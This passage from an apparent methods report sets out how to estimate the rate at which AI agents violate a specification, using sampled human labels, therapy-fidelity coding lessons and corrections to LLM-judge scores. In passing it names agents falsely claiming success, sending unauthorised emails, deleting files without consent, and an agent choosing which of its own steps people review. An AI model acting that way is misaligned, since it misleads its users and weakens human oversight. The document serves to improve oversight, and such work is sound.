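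Stratified sampling divides each conversation into parts, such as early, middle and late, and draws turns from each. Two studies suggest that scores will differ between the parts. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents on an initial request and two follow-ups, every agent scored lower on each follow-up than on the initial request. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had 38 people rate two versions of a character's lines in a negotiation exercise, one written by people and one by a small fine-tuned model. Over 23 turns, ratings of the model's lines fell while ratings of the human lines rose. The gap in overall quality shifted by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale from the first turn to the last.

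To avoid fatigue, each participant in that experiment judged only the first 12 turns or the last 11. A general rise or fall in ratings could therefore reflect the change of raters. That change can't easily explain the widening gap between the two versions, though, because both groups rated both versions.

Stratifying barely improves the precision of the overall estimate. If 1% of turns in the first half of a conversation are violations and 9% in the second, taking equal numbers from each half reduces the variance by only about 3%. The benefit is a separate violation rate for each part, which a developer needs to tell whether a model drifts.

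The fourth method uses an easily obtained signal to find suspicious turns. *SAGE*, for example, flagged agent replies that GPT-4.1 had scored below a threshold, set after people reviewed the model's scores and reasons. Annotators label a larger share of the flagged turns than of the rest, and the project then has to correct for the imbalance.

Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 turns. Annotators label 250 of the flagged turns and find 100 violations, then label 250 of the other 9,500 turns and find two. The raw rate, 102 in 500 or about 20%, is far too high, because the project chose half the turns for looking suspicious. To correct it, each labelled turn must count for all the turns it represents. A flagged turn had a one-in-two chance of selection, so it counts as two, and an unflagged turn had a one-in-38 chance, so it counts as 38. The estimated total is

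100 × 2 + 2 × 38 = 276

or 2.8% of all turns. The two unflagged violations contribute 76 of the 276, so finding one more or one fewer would have moved the estimate by 38. Even so, the standard error is about a quarter smaller than for 500 turns chosen at random, and annotators see 102 violations instead of about 14.

The correction works only if every turn had some chance of selection. Labelling only the flagged turns would give an estimate of 200 violations here and reveal nothing about those the judge missed. The judge's scores on the unlabelled turns can also make the estimate more precise, but annotators shouldn't see the scores, because a visible flag is a machine-proposed label.

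### Scores for turns and scores for conversations

An average of turn labels can differ from a single judgment of the whole conversation even when the same person gives both. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with one of four chatbots for six messages each, mark every reply, and rate the whole conversation at the end. The final ratings tended to follow the marks for later replies more closely than those for earlier ones. An annotator who gives one verdict on a 200-turn episode may likewise give too much weight to how it ended, whereas an average of turn labels gives every turn equal weight.

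Other workers compared two chatbots, either reply by reply or by reading two finished conversations. When one chatbot had no training in dialogue and often made little sense, the better one won 93% of conversations judged reply by reply but only 70% of whole-conversation comparisons. When the two differed mainly in size, the reply-by-reply results showed no difference (49%), and the whole-conversation results showed a slight preference for the larger one (56%). Smith, Hsu and colleagues concluded that no method was best throughout. Obvious faults in single replies stood out turn by turn, but subtle differences tended to emerge only over a whole conversation.

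*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the average of turn ratings matched outside readers' ratings of the whole conversation reasonably well, but didn't match participants' ratings. The paper suggests this is because outside readers can look back at earlier turns, while participants forget them. Adherence annotators are outside readers, so the result is somewhat reassuring for turn labelling, but the written conversations in the study averaged only eight turns.

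All of these are ratings of quality. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) uses a method closer to adherence labelling. Annotators mark whether each turn shows a particular behaviour, and the score is the share of turns that do.

More recent work tends to assess both individual turns and the whole episode. *Pre-Act* (2025) scores an agent's turns against reference answers, then tests the whole task, because turn scores alone can't show whether the agent finished it. In *ToolTurns*, agents ranked differently on dialogue quality than on task completion, with a rank correlation of 0.23. People also agreed with the LLM judge more closely on whether a task had succeeded (a kappa of 0.68) than on quality (0.53, using a kappa that is lenient on near misses).

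*Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026), which has language models act out social scenes, uses two sets of labels. Turn labels mark failures in specific actions, and scene labels mark problems that can't fairly be attributed to a single turn, such as a missing step, an unresolved situation or a bad ending. Adherence annotation could sensibly do the same, since it also needs a way to record omissions. The author settled the labels with a model's help and used no independent raters, so it isn't known whether people agree on scene labels.

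### Segments of therapy sessions

Psychotherapy researchers have long faced the same choice. Trained raters watch or listen to recorded sessions to judge whether therapists follow a treatment manual, which the researchers call adherence. This is much like comparing a model's conversation with its specification. To save time, raters often score only part of a session.

CASAA, a research centre at the University of New Mexico, publishes a widely used coding system for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Coders typically work from a random 20-minute segment, and the current version, *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, still uses a single segment of that length.

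According to the manual for an earlier version, researchers must choose a truly random segment if they want to draw conclusions about the whole treatment. In *Disseminating skills to carers of people with eating disorders*, however, the researchers left out the first and last five minutes of each session so that raters would hear a more substantial part. A similar rule for transcripts would leave out the opening, where users often give their instructions, and the final report, where agents make false claims of success.

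Segments seem to work well for overall impressions. In *Assessment of adherence and competence in cognitive therapy*, Weck, Bohn and colleagues (2011) had four raters judge 34 sessions from either the middle section or the entire recording. For overall adherence, ratings of the middle section had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), comparable with ratings of entire sessions. Ratings of specific aspects of adherence were more reliable when based on entire sessions. According to *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, another team found that random slices of about a third of a motivational interviewing session, or nine minutes, gave agreement close to that for the whole session.

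A later study of a family programme was less favourable to rating segments. Smith, Rudo-Stern and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Observationally Assessing Fidelity to a Family-Centered Child Intervention*, had coders rate 75 sessions in full and, separately, from minute 10 to minute 30. Average scores were mostly similar, but this is weak evidence of agreement because ratings of individual sessions can differ even when the averages match. Reliability ranged from 0.67 to 0.82 for complete sessions and from 0.34 to 0.76 for segments. Coders said they found the segments hard to rate with confidence because some key skills never came up in those 20 minutes.

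The researchers were reluctant to recommend segments, though their reliability figures are very uncertain. They had 25 sessions in each of three groups and double-coded a fifth of them, so each figure is based on about five sessions. They mention having clinicians choose ten meaningful minutes as a possible remedy, which has worked for another parenting programme. This method would be a poor idea for AI agents, because the agent would decide which of its steps people check.

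The two main studies are consistent if a therapist's general manner is visible in almost any 20 minutes of a session, while a particular skill may appear only once. The same should hold for models. A segment of a transcript is probably enough to judge whether a model is preachy, but not whether it asked for consent before deleting files.

*Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* (Narayanan, Steyvers and Atkins, 2014), a study of therapy sessions, also found that session totals were generally more reliable than codes for individual utterances. Two coders can count the same number of open questions without agreeing on which utterances they were. An estimated share of turns in violation may therefore be sound even if many of the individual labels are not, but those labels would then be too unreliable for deciding which turns to fix.

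Rating one session more thoroughly also doesn't make up for rating too few sessions. *Generalizability and Decision Studies of a Treatment Adherence Instrument* analysed 543 recordings of therapy for anxious young people and concluded that a reliable study needs at least ten sessions per patient. The design effect describes the same problem.

The time saved by coding only a segment depends on how detailed the coding is. *Rate My Therapist* reports that coding 20 minutes of motivational interviewing can take 85 minutes, including training. In *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, researchers rated entire sessions of a parenting programme, about 80 minutes each, in 105 minutes on average, not counting training. Detailed coding of a 20-minute segment can therefore take nearly as long as broader rating of an 80-minute session.

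A middle option is to review the whole episode but label it in segments. For *The modular approach to therapy for youths*, coders watched whole sessions and recorded which of 28 techniques the therapist used in each five-minute stretch. Across 174 double-coded sessions, kappa was 0.76. This method saves no viewing time, but coders see the whole session and their labels show roughly when the therapist used each technique.

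### Sampled segments with a summary

The closest example of sampling from long transcripts comes from a study of human conversations. Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, wanted to measure how much each contribution to a public discussion added to what the group already knew. They chose four segments, together about a fifth of the discussion, from each of ten televised debates and ten community meetings, which averaged a little over 200 utterances each.

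Annotators saw the four segments in order. Beside each utterance, the interface showed the topic, the three previous utterances, and a summary of relevant earlier points, which GPT-5 wrote from a running list of each speaker's claims. Annotators rated each utterance from 1 to 4, either for its overall contribution or separately for novelty, relevance and how broad its implications were. A session took about 40 minutes, including a tutorial and a screening test. Just reading the full discussion at ordinary speed would have taken more than half an hour.

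Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.51 and 0.67, which is respectable for such a subjective question. Agreement was this high partly because the researchers removed outlying annotators. If the first two people on a session agreed poorly, the researchers recruited a third and dropped the outlier. They dropped ten of 88 people in all.

Nobody read the full discussions for comparison, so the human ratings can't show what the summary left out. The researchers had GPT-5 rate the same segments with different amounts of earlier text. The next table shows how far, on average, its debate ratings moved from those it gave with the summary.

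| Earlier text shown to GPT-5 | Novelty | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Three previous utterances | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.76 | 0.15 |

Earlier text made little difference to ratings of relevance, which depends mainly on the utterance and the topic, but a large difference to ratings of novelty, which depends on everything that came before. Clauses of a specification probably differ in the same way. Three previous turns would be plenty for judging a rule about tone but could easily be too few for a rule about keeping promises. These figures measure one model's consistency with itself, not whether its ratings were right or whether people would respond to missing context in the same way.

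A summary built for this purpose could also mislead an adherence annotator. Chen and colleagues had their system remove hedges, so a speaker who felt that transport costs were "maybe" too high was recorded as saying they were too high. This does no harm when the question is whether a point is new. But if a user writes that an agent could perhaps email the caterer at some point, and the summary records an instruction to email the caterer, an unauthorised email will look authorised. For adherence, it would be safer to copy the user's instructions and permissions word for word and summarise only the rest.

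In therapy research, background information also helps people who judge a single session. Smith, Rudo-Stern and colleagues gave their coders each family's assessment results in advance because earlier work had found that this made ratings significantly more reliable. *Validation of the Observational Assessment Tool for Tailoring (OATT)* cites the same finding and uses the same practice.

### When to read the whole episode

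Sampling suits violations that are visible in a single turn and common enough to appear in the sample. For violations that depend on earlier context, sampling may reduce the number of labels without much reducing the reading. If an annotator draws 20 turns at random from a 200-turn conversation, the last one falls, on average, at turn 191. An annotator who reads everything before each sampled turn therefore reads nearly the whole conversation and might as well judge all of it. Even a single random turn has, on average, about half the conversation before it.

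Annotators can't identify cumulative violations, such as encouraging emotional over-reliance, by judging turns separately, even if they judge every turn. They can also miss omissions, since an annotator who sees only turns 40, 85 and 130 can't know whether the agent asked for the customer's user ID at turn 12.

The best argument for reading whole episodes is that finding no violations is then much stronger evidence that violations are rare. Suppose annotators read 60 episodes in full, recognise every violation they see, and find none. The developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of episodes contain a violation. If the annotators instead label 20 of the 200 turns in each episode and find none, up to 49% of episodes could still contain one at the same confidence level. To match the full reading, they would have to label 20 turns in each of about 600 episodes, which is the same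 number of turns but requires them to familiarise themselves with ten times as many transcripts.

Reading whole episodes also lets annotators find problems nobody thought to look for, which is a good reason to start a project that way, before deciding which clauses to sample. hamel.dev advises teams to begin by reviewing real conversations in full context, from different types of user and situation, and to put off automated scoring until they understand the patterns of failure.

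The weakness of this argument is that annotators tend to skim long episodes. Skimming also samples the episode, but annotators read whatever looks important, so nobody can calculate what they missed. If they closely read a random sample of 20 turns instead, it is at least clear which turns they covered.

A project can label a sample of turns to check how many violations an annotator misses when reading whole episodes. After one annotator has read a set of episodes in full, a second labels a random sample of turns from them, with the context they need but without seeing the first annotator's labels. If the second annotator finds violations in 30 turns and the first marked only 18 of those, the first is probably missing about 40% of violations of that kind, assuming the second annotator's labels are right.

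## Using a small human sample to correct automated scores

An LLM judge can score every transcript for a few cents each, while people have time to read only some of them. In a two-stage design, the judge scores every transcript and people label a random subset without seeing its scores. Researchers then use the differences between the human labels and the judge's scores on that subset to correct the judge's total.

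Researchers often collect such a subset only to check that the judge is reliable. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), which studies multi-turn conversations, one author repeated 80 of the judge's comparisons by hand and got the same result on quality in 74 of them (92.5%). If the judge favoured the same side in all six disagreements, its score for that side could still be 7.5 percentage points too high.

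Automated scores can still need correction when the judge agrees closely with humans. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges scoring equally good systems. Even with a kappa of 0.81 between judge and humans, tests on the raw scores could find a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Correcting for known error rates

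The older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of violating episodes that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of compliant episodes that it passes:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of episodes, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. In 1,000 episodes, the judge would catch 75 of the 93 episodes with violations and wrongly flag 45 of the other 907, for a total of 120 flags.

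The result depends heavily on the specificity, because most episodes are compliant. A specificity of 0.93 would give a true rate of 6.8%, while 0.97 would give 11.7%. Researchers have to estimate both error rates from the labelled subset, so a small subset leaves a lot of uncertainty.

The corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the same human labels alone. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for when the correction is more precise. By their formula, if 5% of episodes contain a violation, the judge must be right about 96% of the time on both violating and compliant episodes. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision.

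The method's advantage is that a project can reuse old labels when the rate of violations changes. Suppose the labelled set comes from an earlier project that deliberately made half of the examples violations. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the formula still gives 9.3%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. It adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate:

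estimate = judge's overall rate + (human rate on subset − judge's rate on subset)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of all episodes, and on the labelled subset it flags 13% while people find violations in 9%. The corrected estimate of the violation rate is then 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%.

The calculation can also start from the human rate of 9%. The subset contains slightly more flagged episodes than the whole collection, so it probably contains slightly more violations too, and the method lowers the estimate by one point. A refined version, PPI++, weights this adjustment according to how well the judge predicts human labels. With a weight of 0.6, which is about right for the judge in the earlier example, the estimate is 8.4%.

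The next table compares the methods for that judge, assuming that it scores 5,000 episodes and people label 200 of them.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.0 |
| Error-rate correction | ±4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | ±3.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±3.0 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with an imperfect yes-or-no judge and large samples, the unweighted version is always more precise than the error-rate correction, and the best weighting is at least as precise as the unweighted version.

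Prediction-powered inference does need the labelled subset to be a random sample of the transcripts being scored. If the old set were used instead, in which half the episodes were violations, this judge would flag 42.5% of episodes and the humans 50%. The unweighted estimate would then be 12% + 7.5%, or 19.5%, about twice the true rate. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled subset, because the judge would then do better on those transcripts than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

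### How much precision the judge adds

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. If people label n of N transcripts, the effective number of labels, meaning the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge, is

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

When 200 of 5,000 transcripts have human labels, the effective number of labels is 219 if the judge's scores correlate with the human labels at 0.3, 263 at 0.5, 378 at 0.7 and 899 at 0.9. A mediocre judge therefore adds little. Subasic and colleagues found single LLM judges unreliable on their scripted conversations, but combining several signals improved the correlation with human ratings by about 30%. An improvement of that size, from 0.5 to 0.65, would raise the effective number of labels from 263 to 336.

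The formula can also be used to plan how many human labels to collect. Estimating a rate of about 9% to within two percentage points takes 787 human labels without an automated judge, or 435 with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with human labels. At 35 minutes per transcript, the judge saves about 205 hours of annotation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for these calculations.

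Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6) and advises against using a judge below 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43). No judge in *SpecEval* had a kappa above 0.34 with any human annotator. By this rule, none of them was worth using with those labels, although the low agreement may have been due more to the labels than to the judges.

The most relevant application is to agent safety. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and agents that experts had labelled as risky or safe. The experts labelled 52.5% of the conversations risky, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled about 65.5% risky. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.59. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and tried to recover the experts' 52.5% rate.

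Adding the judge's verdicts made the estimate from 100 labels as precise as one from about 143 labels alone, close to the 140 that the formula predicts. Choosing more of the transcripts on which the judge was unsure raised this to 148, and sampling separately from five kinds of application raised it to 157. The intervals contained the true rate as often as they should, whereas intervals from the judge alone almost never contained it. The reduction in labeling is useful, but half the conversations were risky, and the experts judged safety in general, not adherence to a specification.

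The gain in precision can also disappear. Chen and colleagues tested two judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between three pairs of models, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per pair. Weighted prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, and the error-rate correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. The human labels alone would give intervals of about 25 points or slightly less, so these weak judges seem to have added no precision.

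Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Free Lunch* that a judge can make an estimate worse when there are few human labels, because the weight given to the judge's scores is estimated from those labels and is therefore uncertain. For normally distributed scores, the judge helps only if its scores' correlation with the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 30 labels, that threshold is about 0.19.

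### When the human labels are wrong

Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, so annotators' errors bias the estimate. Suppose 10% of episodes contain a violation, and annotators miss 30% of these and wrongly flag 1% of compliant episodes. They will report a rate of 7.9%. Even if the judge is perfect, prediction-powered inference will change its rate from 10% to 7.9% on average. Labelling more transcripts narrows the interval but doesn't remove this bias.

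Labels drafted by a model similar to the judge are worse still. If anchoring leads annotators to miss the same violations as the judge, the human-labeled subset no longer reveals those misses. The correlation between judge and human labels also rises, so the estimate looks more precise. In the earlier example, an increase in correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the effective number of labels from 306 to 899. If the judge itself drafted the labels and annotators accepted them all, the correction would be zero.

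Some reference labels come from models instead of people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges of code quality on 54 sets of code. Experts scored only 15 of the sets, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

One remedy is to correct the human labels in the same way as the judge's. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have an expert adjudicate a random part of the human-labelled subset. Suppose the expert rereads 50 of the 200 transcripts and finds violations in six, where the annotators had found four. The two extra violations are 4% of the 50, so the human rate rises from 9% to 13% and the unweighted estimate from 8% to 12%. Two transcripts raise the estimate by half, so 50 is too few for a precise correction.

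The expert can read a larger share of the transcripts on which annotators disagreed, as long as the researchers account for the oversampling. But every transcript must have some chance of being selected, even those on which the annotators agreed. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, Chew and Williams's method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the ordinary annotators' labels were informative.

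Other methods need no expert but require several imperfect labels for each item. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) assumes that the labels' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and known features of the text. It warns that annotators may make similar errors on texts that are much longer and harder. Researchers could include transcript length as one of the known features, but annotators could still make similar errors on violations that are hard to notice for other reasons.

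### More transcripts or more annotators

Suppose a project has 175 hours, enough for 300 labels at 35 minutes each. It can label 300 transcripts once or 150 transcripts twice.

For estimating a rate, one label per transcript is usually better than two if the annotators' errors roughly balance out. Two labels on the same transcript partly repeat each other, so the design effect applies here too, with r now roughly equal to the annotators' kappa. If kappa is 0.6, two labels on each of 150 transcripts give as much information as 300 / 1.6, or about 188, labels on different transcripts.

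*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found the same pattern when predicting how a panel of annotators would label emotions in dialogue. Spreading a fixed number of labels over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, and significantly better in 14. A second extra label on an item improved predictions 32% to 38% as much as the first.

Two labels per item can be better than one when annotators mostly err in one direction and an expert settles their disagreements. If each annotator independently misses 30% of violations, both miss only 9%. The next table shows the typical error of the estimated rate, in percentage points, without using a judge's scores. It assumes the same annotators as before, a true rate of 10%, and an expert who is always right.

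| Annotation time | One label per transcript | Two labels and adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| 58 hours | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 175 hours | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 350 hours | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The hours exclude adjudication, which would add little because these annotators disagree on only 6% of transcripts. The main problem with a small budget is having too few transcripts, but as the budget grows it becomes the violations that a single annotator misses, which labeling more transcripts once each doesn't fix. A good automated judge helps with the shortage of transcripts but not with the missed violations, so second labels become worthwhile at a smaller budget. They help much less if both annotators tend to miss the same violations.

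Accurate labels matter more for testing a judge. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant episodes. Scored against single labels from these annotators, it would appear to catch only 80% and wrongly flag 4.9%. About 60% of its apparent false alarms would be real violations the annotator had missed. With two labels and adjudication, the figures would be 90% and 2.9%.

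Reaching this accuracy took *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges of computer-use agents, roughly 800 human hours of three-way annotation and review. The team discarded runs with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label. That makes sense for testing a judge, but if a project discarded runs this way when estimating a rate, its human-labeled subset would no longer be random.

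The number of annotators a test needs also depends on whether people are expected to agree. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated how many labels it takes to distinguish a system that reproduces human ratings from one with 30% of its answers scrambled. For safety ratings of 350 conversations, comparing majority verdicts took 5,000 labels, with 40 people rating each conversation. For a set of social media comments, one person per comment was enough. Forty labels on one long transcript would take about 23 hours, so a project with long transcripts would do better to clarify the clause before collecting that many.

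### Rare violations and the longest transcripts

If 2% of episodes contain a violation, a random subset of 200 labeled episodes will include about four with violations. If the judge catches three of those four, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 19% to 99%. If the rate is 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that the subset contains no violations. Arawjo's general advice is to collect at least 30 labels, which is far too few when violations are rare.

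The same judge also adds less precision when violations are rare, because false alarms make up more of its flags. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it makes 200 human labels as precise as 447 would be without it if half the episodes contain a violation, but only as precise as 222 if 1% do. Labelling more of the flagged episodes and reweighting them, as with flagged turns, helps with both problems unless the judge misses many violations.

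Judges may also have different error rates on long transcripts. Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.60 and its specificity to 0.85 on the longest transcripts, and 10% of these contain a violation. The judge would flag 19.5% of them. A developer who corrected this figure with the error rates from shorter transcripts would get 19.3%, almost twice the true violation rate. A model that tends to have longer conversations would then look much less compliant than another model with the same true rate.

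Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with exam questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the error-rate formula. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another model's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better one appear worse with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing error rates between them.

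Prediction-powered inference handles this better, because a random subset includes long transcripts in their usual proportion and the overall estimate remains valid. But if only 5% of transcripts are very long, 200 random labels will include about ten of them, too few to show how well the judge scores long transcripts. Projects that need results for long transcripts should sample them separately. Martinon and colleagues advise at least 50 labels per group for the standard intervals. At 35 minutes each, 50 labels would take about 29 hours, and probably longer for the longest transcripts.
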